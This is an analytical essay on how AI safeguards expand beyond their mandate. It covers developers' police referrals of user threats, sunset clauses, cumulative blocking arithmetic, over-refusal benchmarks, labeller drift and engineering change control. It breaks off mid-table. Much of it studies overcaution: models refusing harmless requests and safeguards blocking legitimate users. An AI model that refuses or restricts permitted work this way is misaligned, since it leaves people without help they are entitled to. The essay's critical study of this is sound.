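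Anthropic applies a stricter rule when a government asks for data. It requires valid legal process, such as a warrant, unless it believes an emergency may result in imminent physical harm or death. It normally tells the user about the request, except in emergencies or when legally prohibited. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman’s Claude ‘diary’ threat to shoot up sheriff’s office* notes that Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from law enforcement, but that the report doesn't count referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative. OpenAI's policy for government requests also has an exception for emergencies involving danger of death or serious physical injury.

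Several of Anthropic's referrals became public in 2026. In September, a Florida woman wrote to Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next day she mentioned a new gun. After Anthropic reported her, deputies arrested her and booked her on a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. In November, a South Korean man told Claude that he would blow up Anthropic's headquarters. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Reportedly Alerted FBI* reports that police searched his home on 2 December and found no explosives. He said he had been joking out of frustration with Claude's answers. Police did not formally book him but were still considering charges.

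Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, recounts a third case, in which a user said he had bought a rifle and named Dario Amodei as his target. Brinsa, a consultant, objects that Anthropic hasn't published who decides on referrals, how quickly or against what threshold, though he doesn't object to the referrals themselves. In this case and the Korean one, the people threatened were the referring company's own staff. Such threats can be real, but employees who feel threatened aren't well placed to judge whether a stranger's joke is a credible threat.

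#### What to require before an irreversible step

Failing to report can also cause irreversible harm, as Tumbler Ridge showed. Mistakes in either direction have victims, so a reviewer can't settle the matter by always choosing the more cautious option, but they can make fewer mistakes.

Two people should agree before the developer refers a case to the police. One should be from outside the team that investigated the case and, if the company is the target, ideally from outside the company. This takes an hour, which is short compared with the eight days between the man's messages in the Korean case and the police search of his home. The developer should send the police the whole conversation, including the model's replies, because a threat reads differently if the chatbot proposed a role-play. It should later ask what the police found and use the answers to adjust its threshold for referrals.

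Counting referrals shouldn't be difficult. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page already states that the company made 126,597 reports about child sexual abuse to the American clearing house for such reports in the first half of 2026. A developer could publish the number of referrals for violence, along with how many led to a charge and how many the police closed as harmless. These figures wouldn't give an exact error rate, because some dangerous people are never charged if the police intervene in time. But they would make it much easier to tell whether a looser threshold was catching more plots or more jokes about violence.

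### Why safeguards accumulate

People notice when a safeguard fails to stop serious harm much more than when it blocks a legitimate request. After Tumbler Ridge, victims' families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, a Canadian minister summoned its executives, and Sam Altman apologised. British Columbia sued in September 2026. A user whose legitimate request is blocked usually just looks elsewhere. An employee who proposes removing a safeguard therefore risks being blamed for the next attack, and gets little credit if thousands of people receive better answers.

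The restrictions OpenAI announced in October 2026 show the imbalance. ChatGPT will give teenagers less practical information about weapons and security systems "even when there's no sign of violent intent", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. It will also stop reconstructing past mass attacks for users of any age, including which weapons the attackers used and how they got them. *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes* reports that this applies whatever the user's reason, even if the information is available elsewhere online.

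OpenAI's worry that such details could add to an attacker's notoriety is reasonable, and it announced the change openly, so this isn't mandate creep. But a student writing an essay about gun laws may need to know how attackers obtained their weapons, which is one of the main facts in that debate. She will probably find it in a newspaper archive, and OpenAI will never hear from her, whereas it would be widely reported if a future attacker had used ChatGPT to study earlier attacks.

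Blocked use is sometimes visible. ChatGPT subscribers who disliked safety routing complained loudly, and the search in South Korea made the news. Developers also loosen rules when enough users complain. Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier for Fable 5 and dropped its blanket ban on campaign content after users objected. These users knew that a rule had stopped them, and many were professionals or paying customers with a reason to complain. Safeguards are more likely to accumulate when the people they block are young, scattered, embarrassed or unaware that they were blocked.

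### Deciding in advance when a safeguard ends

Since few people will ask for a safeguard's removal, the developer should decide when it introduces the safeguard what would end it.

A trial period limits how far a new safeguard can spread before anyone has evaluated it. The developer can apply the safeguard to 5% of users and compare them with the rest, or run it in shadow mode, where the classifier records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing. Shadow mode gives a good estimate of false positives with almost no effect on users, but it is the wrong choice if people are already exploiting a serious gap.

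A safeguard with an expiry date stops unless somebody makes the case for keeping it, whereas one with only a review date continues if everyone forgets the review. For example, the developer could decide that its classifier will go back to reading conversations separately if nobody has completed the review by 1 August.

A withdrawal condition is a finding that ends the safeguard. The developer might decide to withdraw the thirty-conversation check if fewer than one in 200 flagged accounts shows signs of a real attempt. It has to choose this threshold before seeing the results, because a team that has spent three months building something can interpret almost any figure as encouraging.

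Automatic expiry is dangerous for a safeguard against catastrophe, because a missed renewal date could leave the public exposed. Such a safeguard should stay on after its expiry date, and someone outside the team should then have a fixed number of days to renew or withdraw it. The developer can let a lower-stakes safeguard lapse, such as a limit on chatbot flattery. Chemical plants have long put time limits on temporary changes for similar reasons.

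#### How often legislatures let a law expire

Legislatures have tried expiry dates, called sunset clauses, for decades, with discouraging results. When Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act after the attacks of September 2001, it put a sunset on sixteen surveillance provisions. It made fourteen of them permanent when it reauthorised the Act in 2006. It extended the other two several times, and they lapsed only in March 2020.

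Parliament passed Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in a few days in November 1974, after bombs in Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. It repeatedly renewed or re-enacted these temporary powers for over 25 years, then replaced them with a permanent Act. Under the Coronavirus Act 2020, the House of Commons voted every six months on whether to continue the Act's temporary provisions. It voted to renew them each of the three times, although most of those still in force expired on schedule in March 2022.

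Sunset clauses sometimes work. In 2007, Canada's House of Commons refused to extend two anti-terrorism powers, preventive arrest and compulsory investigative hearings, and they lapsed. Parliament had to pass a new law to bring them back in 2013.

These are famous cases and mostly concern terrorism, so they can't show how often renewal happens in general. They suggest that an expiry date achieves little if renewal is easy. In the Coronavirus Act votes, for instance, MPs had to accept or reject the temporary provisions as a package. Few would vote to end all of them during a pandemic because they disliked one power.

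A developer can keep renewal from becoming a formality by reviewing each safeguard separately and requiring new evidence each time. The proposer should have to answer the original questions about harm and legitimate use again, with data from the period when the safeguard was running. After renewing a temporary safeguard twice, the developer should decide openly whether to make it permanent.

### Did OpenAI relax its mental-health restrictions?

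Companies rarely say plainly that a safeguard has made a product worse for some users and can now be relaxed, but Altman did so on X on 14 October 2025. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no such problems. Because the company had since mitigated the serious issues and had new tools, he said, it would be able to relax the restrictions safely in most cases.

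He promised that within weeks a new version of ChatGPT would let people choose a personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o. He also promised that in December OpenAI would allow more for adults who had verified their age, including erotica. The next day, after a wave of criticism, he added that the company was not loosening any of its policies on mental health.

OpenAI came closest to keeping its promise about personality, releasing GPT-5.1 in November 2025 with a warmer default tone and a wider choice of styles. It postponed the adult features from December to the first quarter of 2026, then delayed them again in March, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved them indefinitely.

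OpenAI expanded its safeguards for distress in the meantime. Less than two weeks after Altman's post, it extended the self-harm section of its Model Spec to delusions and mania. In May 2026, it introduced the safety summaries that carry worrying remarks from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI also set limits on these safeguards, such as its 2025 policy of not reporting self-harm to the police, but overall it moved towards more intervention.

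So OpenAI changed the tone but did not clearly withdraw a safeguard. That may have been the right decision. Its own comparison found that GPT-5 handled conversations about suicide much better than GPT-4o, which is a good reason to keep sending them to the newer model. But nobody outside the company can tell whether it kept its word. Altman never listed the restrictions he had in mind, and his clarification the next day made them harder to guess. He also grouped them with erotica, which OpenAI had restricted for other reasons as well.

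OpenAI could have let outsiders check its promise by naming a rule, a date and a measurement. For instance, it could have said that from 1 December ChatGPT would no longer switch models over ordinary sadness, and that the company would publish the number of switched messages before and after that date. If the number hadn't fallen, users would have known that the restriction was still there.

### How small changes add up

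An expiry date applies to one safeguard at a time. Gradual expansion is harder to catch because each step may be small enough to deserve approval.

Suppose a developer rejects any update that blocks more than 1% of the legitimate requests the previous version allowed. Ten updates in a row each block 0.5%, so all ten pass. Out of 1,000,000 legitimate requests, the first update blocks 5,000 and leaves 995,000. The second blocks 0.5% of those, or 4,975, and so on. If each update blocks a share *r* of what is left, the share blocked after *n* updates is:

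1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

With *r* = 0.005 and *n* = 10, that comes to about 4.9%, nearly five times the limit.

| Updates of 0.5% each | Legitimate requests blocked since the baseline |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 3 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 22.2% |

To prevent this, the developer should compare every update with the baseline as well as with the last version. If the 1% limit also applied to the total, the third update would fail. The developer could then loosen something else, make the update narrower, or openly decide that the safeguard justifies a higher total. That decision would reset the total to zero. The total shouldn't reset automatically each January, since the safeguard could then keep expanding in slightly larger yearly steps.

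The total can also hide losses to some users. If a developer loosens its rules on biology and tightens them on chemistry by the same amount, the overall share of blocked requests stays the same, but chemists are worse off. The developer should therefore keep a separate total for each subject and, where possible, for each group of users.

The total also doesn't show whether the mandate has grown. The whole 4.9% might fall within a safety margin around biological weapons, in which case the safeguard has become more cautious about its original job. Or a single update might block only 0.01% of requests, all of them about recreational drugs, which are outside the mandate. Someone has to read a sample of the newly blocked requests and compare them with the baseline purpose.

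### Rerunning the same requests

To measure how far a safeguard has expanded over many updates, a developer or an outside auditor can run the same set of legitimate requests through every new version. Real traffic is a poor substitute because people learn which questions a system refuses and stop asking them, so the refusal rate may fall even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou made this kind of comparison in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), putting the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On a set of 100 sensitive questions, GPT-4 directly answered 21% in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. This shows that two models from the same company can move in opposite directions within three months. It isn't evidence that GPT-4 had become overcautious, because a model should decline many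 of those questions. GPT-4's refusals also became much shorter, so users got less explanation.

#### Tests for over-refusal

Over-refusal is when a model declines a harmless request. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2024) tests for this with 250 safe questions that superficially resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program), and includes 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe questions. Without that prompt, which was a few sentences of standing instructions, the same model refused less than half as many.

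*OR-Bench* (Cui and colleagues, 2024) is much larger, with 80,000 harmless prompts that language models wrote to sound harmful. Across dozens of models, those that refused more of the truly harmful prompts generally refused more of the harmless ones too. An auditor therefore needs to test both kinds of prompt, because a new version that blocks fewer legitimate requests may be more precise or just weaker.

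These public sets have limits as audit tools. Their prompts are deliberately provocative, so the percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users meet a refusal. Developers can also train on the prompts, after which a model may correctly answer the question about killing a Python process but still refuse a farmer's question about anthrax. Counting refusals also misses partial answers. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to prefer "safe completions", which answer as much of a risky request as the model safely can. An answer that omits the one paragraph the user needed isn't a refusal, so the auditor has to grade how useful each answer is.

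#### A workable design

When the developer sets the baseline, the auditor collects about 1,000 legitimate requests, with personal details removed from any that come from real users. Most should be ordinary, but a few hundred should be close to the limit of what the baseline permits, because expansion shows up there first. People who know the subject confirm that the baseline permits each request. The team that trains the safeguard never sees the set.

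For each new version, the auditor runs every request several times, because the same model can answer a request once and refuse it the next time. The auditor records whether the system answered fully, answered partly, refused, switched models or flagged the account. Two people then judge the changes against the baseline wording, not the latest wording.

On a set of 1,000 requests, an update that blocks 0.5% will stop about five. That is easily confused with random variation, so a comparison with the last version may show nothing. A comparison with the baseline is more relevant, and after ten such updates it will show about 49 blocked requests, which is hard to miss.

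The set will slowly go out of date as people ask about things that didn't exist when the auditor collected it. The auditor can add a new batch of requests each year but should keep reporting the results for the old ones separately. If a developer replaced the old requests instead, it would lose its record of what the safeguard used to allow.

### When threats become rare

A safeguard can also widen without any update to its text if the people who label training examples gradually broaden the concepts they apply. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari et al., *Science*, 2018) showed in seven experiments how easily people's standards shift.

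In the basic experiment, participants saw 1,000 dots one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range. That proportion stayed the same for one group but fell to 6% for the other. As blue dots became rare, people in the second group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This shift still occurred when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become less common, and when they instructed and paid participants to stay consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, participants called a narrower range of shades blue.

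The effect also appeared in judgements closer to a safeguard's work. Participants looked at 800 computer-generated faces and said which ones were threatening. As the threatening faces became rare, they began to see threats in faces they had previously judged harmless. In another experiment, participants acted as an ethics committee and ruled on 240 research proposals. When clearly unethical proposals became scarce, they started rejecting ambiguous ones they would have approved before.

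A successful safeguard could create the same conditions for its own labellers. Suppose half of the requests they see in January are dangerous, and the developer then stops most of the attackers. By June, only one in twenty is dangerous. A labeller who looks for the worst request in the pile will still find one, but it may be a question about food poisoning. If she marks such requests as dangerous and the developer trains the next classifier on her labels, it will block more harmless biology questions, even though the written rules haven't changed.

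The effect may not be as large in practice. The participants made quick judgements in a laboratory without detailed written criteria, whereas labellers work from instructions and can consult colleagues. The participants also usually didn't learn whether they had been right. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu and colleagues, 2021) found that people widened the category as targets became rare if they got no feedback, but tended to miss the rare targets if they did get it, which would be a worse mistake for a weapons classifier.

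A developer can check for drift by mixing some of January's requests into June's batch and comparing the labels. If the labellers now flag requests that they passed in January, the developer should correct the new labels before training on them. The developer can also keep the proportion of dangerous examples roughly constant by adding old ones.

Developers increasingly use language models to label requests, and the same check works for them. A model that labels fifty requests in a single prompt might label a request differently depending on how many of the earlier ones were dangerous. The developer can test for this by placing the same borderline request among mostly dangerous requests, then among mostly harmless ones, and comparing the labels. This effect can't occur when the model reads each request in a separate conversation.

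## Whether engineering change control transfers to safeguard policies

Nuclear plants, chemical plants and medical device makers have managed small changes to dangerous systems for much longer than AI developers have. They use change control, which means classifying, assessing, approving and recording each modification before it takes effect. An AI developer could copy one of their procedures. But engineers designed these procedures to prevent accidents, and a safeguard that expands beyond its original purpose may never cause one.

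### Nuclear plants

Amending the licence of an American nuclear plant can take the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a year, so requiring an amendment for every new valve would delay repairs. The federal rule 10 CFR 50.59, published as *Changes, tests, and experiments* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, sets out which changes the operator may make without an amendment. The operator compares each proposed change with the operator's final safety analysis report, which describes the plant and shows how it would withstand various accidents.

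The operator works through four steps:

1. It checks whether the change would alter the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the licence. If so, it needs an amendment.
2. It screens the change by asking whether it affects a design function, the way the plant performs or controls that function, or the analysis showing that the function will work. Repainting a corridor doesn't, but a pump that starts more slowly might.
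3. It evaluates any change that affects one of these against eight criteria, and needs the NRC's approval if the change meets even one.
4. It records and reports the changes it makes alone.

Inspection guidance in NRC's *10 CFR 50.59 Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001) likewise separates the changes that need a recorded evaluation from those that need approval. Under the eight criteria, the operator needs approval if a change would:

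1. make an accident covered by the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a new type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a new result;
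7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material, such as the metal around the fuel;
8. depart from the method of evaluation that the operator used to show that the plant is safe.

The eighth criterion stops an operator from making a risky change look safe by changing the calculation. It allows a new method only if the results are conservative or essentially the same, or if the NRC has approved the method for that purpose.

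A 1999 rewrite of the rule added the words "more than minimal" (Federal Register, 1999). The earlier version required the operator to get approval for any "unreviewed safety question", which included changes that might increase the chance of an accident at all. Read strictly, that could cover almost any change.

The operator has to write an evaluation explaining why each change it makes alone didn't need NRC approval. At least every 24 months, it sends the NRC a brief description of these changes and a summary of each evaluation. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends.

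Letting the operator classify its own changes is the weak point. Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre plant with ones that had nearly 400 more tubes each, and relied on 50.59 for much of the redesign. A tube leaked in January 2012, after about a year of use. The leak released very little radioactivity, but inspectors found unexpected wear in thousands of tubes, and the plant never reopened. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the agency had missed an opportunity to find weaknesses in the operator's evaluation.

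### Chemical plants

In March 1974, staff at a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough found a crack in one of six connected reactors. They removed the reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. The pipe had to bend because the reactors stood at different heights. The official inquiry found that nobody had calculated the forces on the bend, and that the only drawing was a full-size chalk sketch on the workshop floor. The works engineer had left and the company hadn't replaced him, so nobody on site had the training to notice the problem. On 1 June, the pipe gave way and a cloud of escaping vapour exploded, killing 28 people. Engineers still disagree about what broke first, but few defend how the company made the change.

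The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted its own rule in 1992 to protect employees from chemical accidents, as it explains in *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The standard doesn't mention Flixborough, but paragraph (l) of OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* covers most of what went wrong there. Before any change, the employer has to consider:

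- the technical basis for it;
- its effect on safety and health;
- any changes to operating procedures;
- how long the change needs to last;
- who must authorise it.

The employer must also inform and train the affected workers before the process restarts. If the modification alters the plant's safety information, a pre-startup review must confirm that the equipment matches its design.

The procedure doesn't apply to a "replacement in kind", which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification. Replacing a worn valve with a new one that meets the same specification qualifies. Using a valve with a different seal may not, even if it fits the pipe, because the chemicals could dissolve the seal. The exemption saves a lot of paperwork, but it only works if the specification covers everything that matters.

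OSHA requires temporary changes to have a stated time period but sets no maximum. Its non-binding guidance warns that temporary changes have caused catastrophes and tend to become permanent if nobody monitors the time limit. But the temporary pipe at Flixborough failed after two months, so a three-month limit would not have prevented the deaths there. A temporary change needs the same assessment as a permanent one, as well as an end date.

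No regulator has to approve these changes. The employer writes its own authorisation rules and checks every three years that it is following them. At least one person who knows the process takes part in the check.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears many devices through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. A modified device needs a new 510(k) if the change could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change in the device's intended use. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change* (2017) helps manufacturers apply this regulation:

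1. The manufacturer asks whether it is making the change to improve safety or effectiveness significantly, for instance after injuries. If so, it probably needs a new submission.
2. Otherwise, it works through questions about the device's labelling, technology and materials.
3. Where those questions don't settle the matter, it looks for new risks and significant changes to existing ones.
4. It tests the modified device, and reconsiders its decision if the results are unexpected.
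5. It either files a submission or records why it didn't need one.

The manufacturer compares the modified device with the version in its most recently cleared 510(k), so a series of small changes can add up to one that needs a submission. An attempt to make a device much safer gets extra scrutiny because the fix may fail or introduce a different danger. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) describes exceptions for software. A patch that strengthens cybersecurity and affects nothing else usually needs no submission, and neither does one that only restores the cleared specification.

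#### Intended use

A device's intended use is its general purpose or function, including the diseases and patients it is for. Suppose a manufacturer sells an inhaler for use when people have symptoms, then rewrites the instructions so that healthy people use it every day. The inhaler itself hasn't changed, but it is now meant to prevent a disease instead of treating one, in people who have less to gain and may suffer the same side effects. The original evidence doesn't show that healthy people should use it daily, so the manufacturer probably needs a new submission. If the new purpose is different enough, the device no longer counts as substantially equivalent and the manufacturer can't use a 510(k). If the manufacturer instead drops one of three cleared uses, it probably doesn't need a submission.

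These thresholds cause disputes. FDA acknowledges that it and manufacturers sometimes interpret "major" and "significant" differently. According to the law firm Sidley (2017), FDA tried to update its guidance in 2011, and manufacturers claimed this would greatly increase the number of submissions. Congress withdrew the draft the following year.

#### Approving future changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan, which has three parts, lets FDA approve modifications before the manufacturer makes them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI.

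Suppose a company makes software that detects strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it whenever hospitals buy new scanners. Its description of modifications would list the scanners it plans to cover. Its modification protocol would explain how it will retrain and test the software, and might require each version to find at least 95% of the strokes in scans it wasn't trained on. Its impact assessment would weigh the benefits and risks, including the risk that the software gets worse on old scanners. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the company can release any planned version that passes the tests.

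In the December 2024 edition of its guidance, FDA warned that departing from an authorised plan would generally make a device illegal to sell. It also recommended telling users that the device has such a plan and that updates may change how it performs.

A predetermined change control plan generally can't authorise a new intended use for a device. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* quotes FDA's 2024 draft for all devices, under which planned modifications must keep a device "within the device's intended use". Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* notes that the 2025 guidance explains when a modification still needs a new submission. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) finds some "wiggle room" in this limit for certain changes to the specific diseases or patients a device covers.

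### The argument for copying these procedures

The transfer argument has four premises:

1. Safeguard developers and these industries have a similar problem, because an organisation under pressure to move quickly keeps modifying a system that other people's safety depends on.
2. Change control has reduced that problem.
3. The conditions that make change control work also exist for safeguards.
4. The problem that change control reduces includes mandate creep.

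Safeguard updates resemble engineering changes in that both can be made under time pressure. A developer patching a classifier on a Friday evening, like a factory manager who wants production back by Monday, has a reason to rush the change.

It is hard to show that change control works. Flixborough is an example of what can happen without it, but the change at San Onofre went badly even with it in place. Industries that adopted change control also improved their equipment and training, so nobody can easily say how many accidents it prevented. But calculating the forces on a pipe before using it takes little effort, so the evidence for requiring such checks doesn't have to be very strong.

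The third premise is partly true, and the fourth is mostly false.

### What carries over

Sorting changes into tiers transfers well to safeguard policies. Neither nuclear operators nor device manufacturers seek approval for every change, and an AI developer can use the classes of change described earlier to decide which ones need a full review. Like a nuclear operator, the developer should also have to explain in writing why a change didn't need approval. A reviewer can then check a sample of the changes that staff classed as minor, since a problem like the one at San Onofre would be among them.

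A documented baseline also carries over, but developers should copy the device version because it would catch gradual expansion of a safeguard that the nuclear version would miss. A device manufacturer keeps comparing its product with the version FDA last cleared. Under 50.59, however, the safety analysis report is treated as including changes the operator has since made without approval, so each change becomes part of the standard for the next.

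Assessing a change before release is just as useful for a classifier as for a pipe. Developers can easily borrow the nuclear rule against changing the method of evaluation. If a team replaces its test requests in the same update as its classifier, a fall in false positives may only mean the new test is easier. The team should run the old test on both versions of the classifier before switching tests.

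Advance approval of a class of changes solves more of a developer's practical problems than any other practice discussed here. Retraining a stroke detector for a new scanner is much like retraining a classifier to catch new phrasings of a forbidden request. Unlike a general permission for routine patches, the medical device version includes a pass mark chosen before anyone sees the results and a penalty for departing from the plan. A safeguard plan could copy the penalty by making an update lapse automatically if it fails the agreed tests.

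### What strains the comparison

#### People try to defeat safeguards

An AI safeguard's failure rate depends on how hard people try to get past it, which makes it harder to predict than a pipe's. If engineers know the pressure in a pipe and the strength of its metal, their calculation stays true after they publish it. Once a safeguard is in use, people may try harder to get past it or share a method that works. A nuclear operator can estimate whether a change makes an accident more frequent, but a developer's estimate of how often its classifier will fail may be out of date within a week.

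Medical device manufacturers face a milder version of this problem. The FDA says that traditional statistical methods can't determine the probability of a software failure, and that manufacturers who can't estimate the overall probability of harm should judge the risk by its severity alone. That works for a pump that might deliver a fatal dose. But severity alone could justify almost any safeguard, so a safeguard developer still needs a rough estimate of likelihood and has to update that estimate after release.

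Adversaries make testing before release less informative, but they don't make change control useless. Developers also need to keep monitoring after release and to have a quick route for patches, like the one the FDA allows for cybersecurity.

#### Some changes can't wait

The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, excluding time spent waiting for the manufacturer. That is far too slow for an urgent safeguard patch.

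Nuclear and medical device regulation also allow for emergencies. A separate nuclear rule lets an operator depart from its licence when this is immediately necessary to protect the public, if a licensed senior operator approves. When a device manufacturer has an urgent public health reason to add a new contraindication (a warning that certain people shouldn't use the device), FDA doesn't intend to object if the manufacturer adds it and tells existing users at once. The manufacturer then sends FDA the new label in a submission marked "change being effected". Both routes resemble the provisional approval that an on-call reviewer could give to an urgent safeguard patch. So the need for speed is a good reason not to copy the ordinary 510(k) timetable, but it is a weak argument against change control in general.

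#### Nobody has written an exact specification

An engineer can check two valves against the same drawing, but there is no comparable way to check a trained classifier. Two versions trained on the same written rules may disagree about a particular request, and nobody can predict all the disagreements by reading the rules. A retrained classifier therefore shouldn't count as a replacement in kind just because its rules haven't changed.

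A developer can write a specification for a safeguard's behaviour rather than for its model parameters. The specification might count a new version as a replacement in kind if it agrees with the old one on at least 995 of 1,000 fixed requests and none of the disagreements concern a new subject. The FDA's change control plans for AI devices are similar because the manufacturer commits to measured results rather than to particular model parameters. This shows that regulators can apply change control to learned behaviour.

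Doctors can usually find out later whether a patient assessed by the stroke detector had a stroke. But an AI developer may never learn whether a person who asked about a toxin meant to kill someone or was writing a novel, so the safeguard's pass mark measures agreement with labellers rather than accuracy.

#### People disagree about what counts as harm

Engineers can disagree about how likely an accident like the Flixborough explosion is while agreeing that it would be bad. With AI safeguards, people often disagree about whether the outcome being prevented is harmful. For example, a security researcher may see a working demonstration of a software flaw as the quickest way to get it fixed, while the company that wrote the software sees it as an attack.

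Change control needs somebody with authority to decide what the safeguard should prevent. Reviewers can then check later changes against that decision. Not everyone has to agree with it, so a developer that decides to block all demonstrations of software flaws could run an excellent change-control process for a mandate that hardly any researcher accepts.

### Is it still safe, or is it still its job?

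The most serious problem with the transfer argument is its fourth premise. Most change control is meant to check whether a modified system is still safe, whereas a reviewer looking for mandate creep has to check whether the system is still doing its own job.

Suppose a nuclear plant starts piping warm water to a greenhouse next door. Under 50.59, the operator would ask whether the pipe could make an accident more likely or cause a new kind, but not whether a power plant should be heating greenhouses. That is reasonable, because the public has no reason to object to the extra job if the plant is equally safe. A safeguard's extra job is different because it usually means blocking or reporting more people. Those people are worse off even if the safeguard works perfectly and prevents a real harm, so somebody should have decided openly that this was acceptable.

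An AI developer that copied these industries' rules unchanged could make mandate creep worse. If reviewers only check whether a safeguard still stops what it used to stop, an update that blocks more will nearly always pass. The FDA's extra scrutiny of major safety improvements partly corrects for this, because a manufacturer can't skip review by saying that a change only makes the device safer.

The intended-use rule comes closest to what a reviewer needs. It applies even if the device hasn't changed and the new use is harmless, and it limits what a manufacturer can get approved in advance. A safeguard developer could adopt almost the same rule by requiring a new decision for any major change to a safeguard's mandate, however well the safeguard performs.

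FDA's rules for device changes and the rules for safeguard updates shouldn't be treated as identical. When FDA receives a submission for a new use, it considers whether the device is safe and effective for that use, but not usually whether the manufacturer should be in that business at all. A board reviewing a safeguard has to decide whether the safeguard should serve the new purpose, because a classifier could be very effective at blocking political jokes even if that is outside its mandate.

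The other reason is that the intended use can be hard to identify. FDA describes a move from a general use to a more specific one as among the most difficult changes to assess. If it has cleared a laser for cutting soft tissue, that wording alone doesn't settle whether removing a particular kind of tumour is a new use. Similarly, the phrase "real-world harm" didn't settle whether a weapons rule covered drones.

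### Safety cases and the EU AI Act

Some researchers want AI developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The offshore oil and rail industries already use them. Safety cases could address some of the objections above because developers have to state their assumptions and revise the argument when those assumptions stop being true.

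*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) shows how this could work for safeguards. Its hypothetical developer has testers attack the safeguards and estimates how much effort an evasion takes. The developer then uses the estimate to model how many people would still manage to misuse the system, and keeps updating the result after release. Unlike an ordinary accident analysis, this calculation includes attackers.

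*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, deals more directly with change. It borrows a method from self-driving cars. The developer connects claims in the safety case to measurements, and if a measurement moves outside its limit, the developer knows which part of the argument to reconsider. The paper applies this method to a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

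Neither proposal would normally detect mandate creep, because the main claim in both is that the risk is low. A classifier might support that claim very well even if it blocked half of all computer science questions. The developer could fix this by adding a second claim, that the safeguard acts only on conduct within its mandate, and using blocked requests as evidence. An update that made the second claim false would then require a decision, even if it reduced the risk.

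A written argument can also merely confirm what everyone already believes. After a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, an official review found that those who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A developer's staff could just as easily assume that their safeguard is within its mandate. Someone should therefore be assigned to look for blocked requests that fall outside that mandate.

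The European Union's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, when a high-risk AI system undergoes a "substantial modification." The Act defines this as a change, made after the system reaches the market or enters service, that the provider didn't plan for in the initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or modify the intended purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

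If a company sells software for sorting job applications and then adapts it to choose which employees to dismiss, the software needs another assessment because its purpose has changed, even if it is just as accurate. As with the FDA's plans, a system that keeps learning doesn't need another assessment for changes that the provider specified in advance and included in the initial one.

The Act therefore contains both questions a reviewer needs, but it doesn't apply them to most safeguards on chatbots. The duty to repeat the assessment covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and for many of these the provider carries out the assessment itself. General-purpose models have separate rules. In 2025, the European Commission suggested that a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model should generally count as the provider of a new model if the modification uses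 more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Extending a classifier would use far less than that, however many people it affected. A developer could still adopt the Act's definition and apply it to each safeguard separately.

### One classifier and two updates

Suppose a developer has a cyber classifier that sends requests for help with attacks on other people's computers to a weaker model. Its mandate is to protect the owners and users of those computers from theft, damage and disruption. The developer adapts change control as follows:

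1. Staff retrieve the mandate as the developer last openly authorised it.
2. They check whether the update changes the harm, the protected interest, the conduct or the permitted action. If it does, it goes to the board.
3. If the mandate stays the same, they check whether an authorised plan covers the update.
4. They test its effects on attackers and on legitimate users, with pass marks that they set beforehand.
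5. They get the approval that its class requires, and record why it belongs in that class.
6. They release it with a log entry, any notice that users need and, for a temporary change, an end date.

In January, the board authorises a plan for updating the safeguard to catch new techniques for attacking other people's computers. An update passes if it catches at least 90 of 100 test attacks and newly blocks no more than 5 of 10,000 legitimate requests. The plan also limits the total number of legitimate requests newly blocked since the baseline.

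In March, security researchers discover malware that spreads through add-ons for coding assistants. Staff retrain the classifier to recognise requests for it. In April, an engineer suggests extending the classifier to tools that remove copy protection from e-books. She points out that these tools resemble malware, since both defeat a security measure, so the extension would take little work. The results are:

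| | New malware technique | Tools that break copy protection |
|---|---|---|
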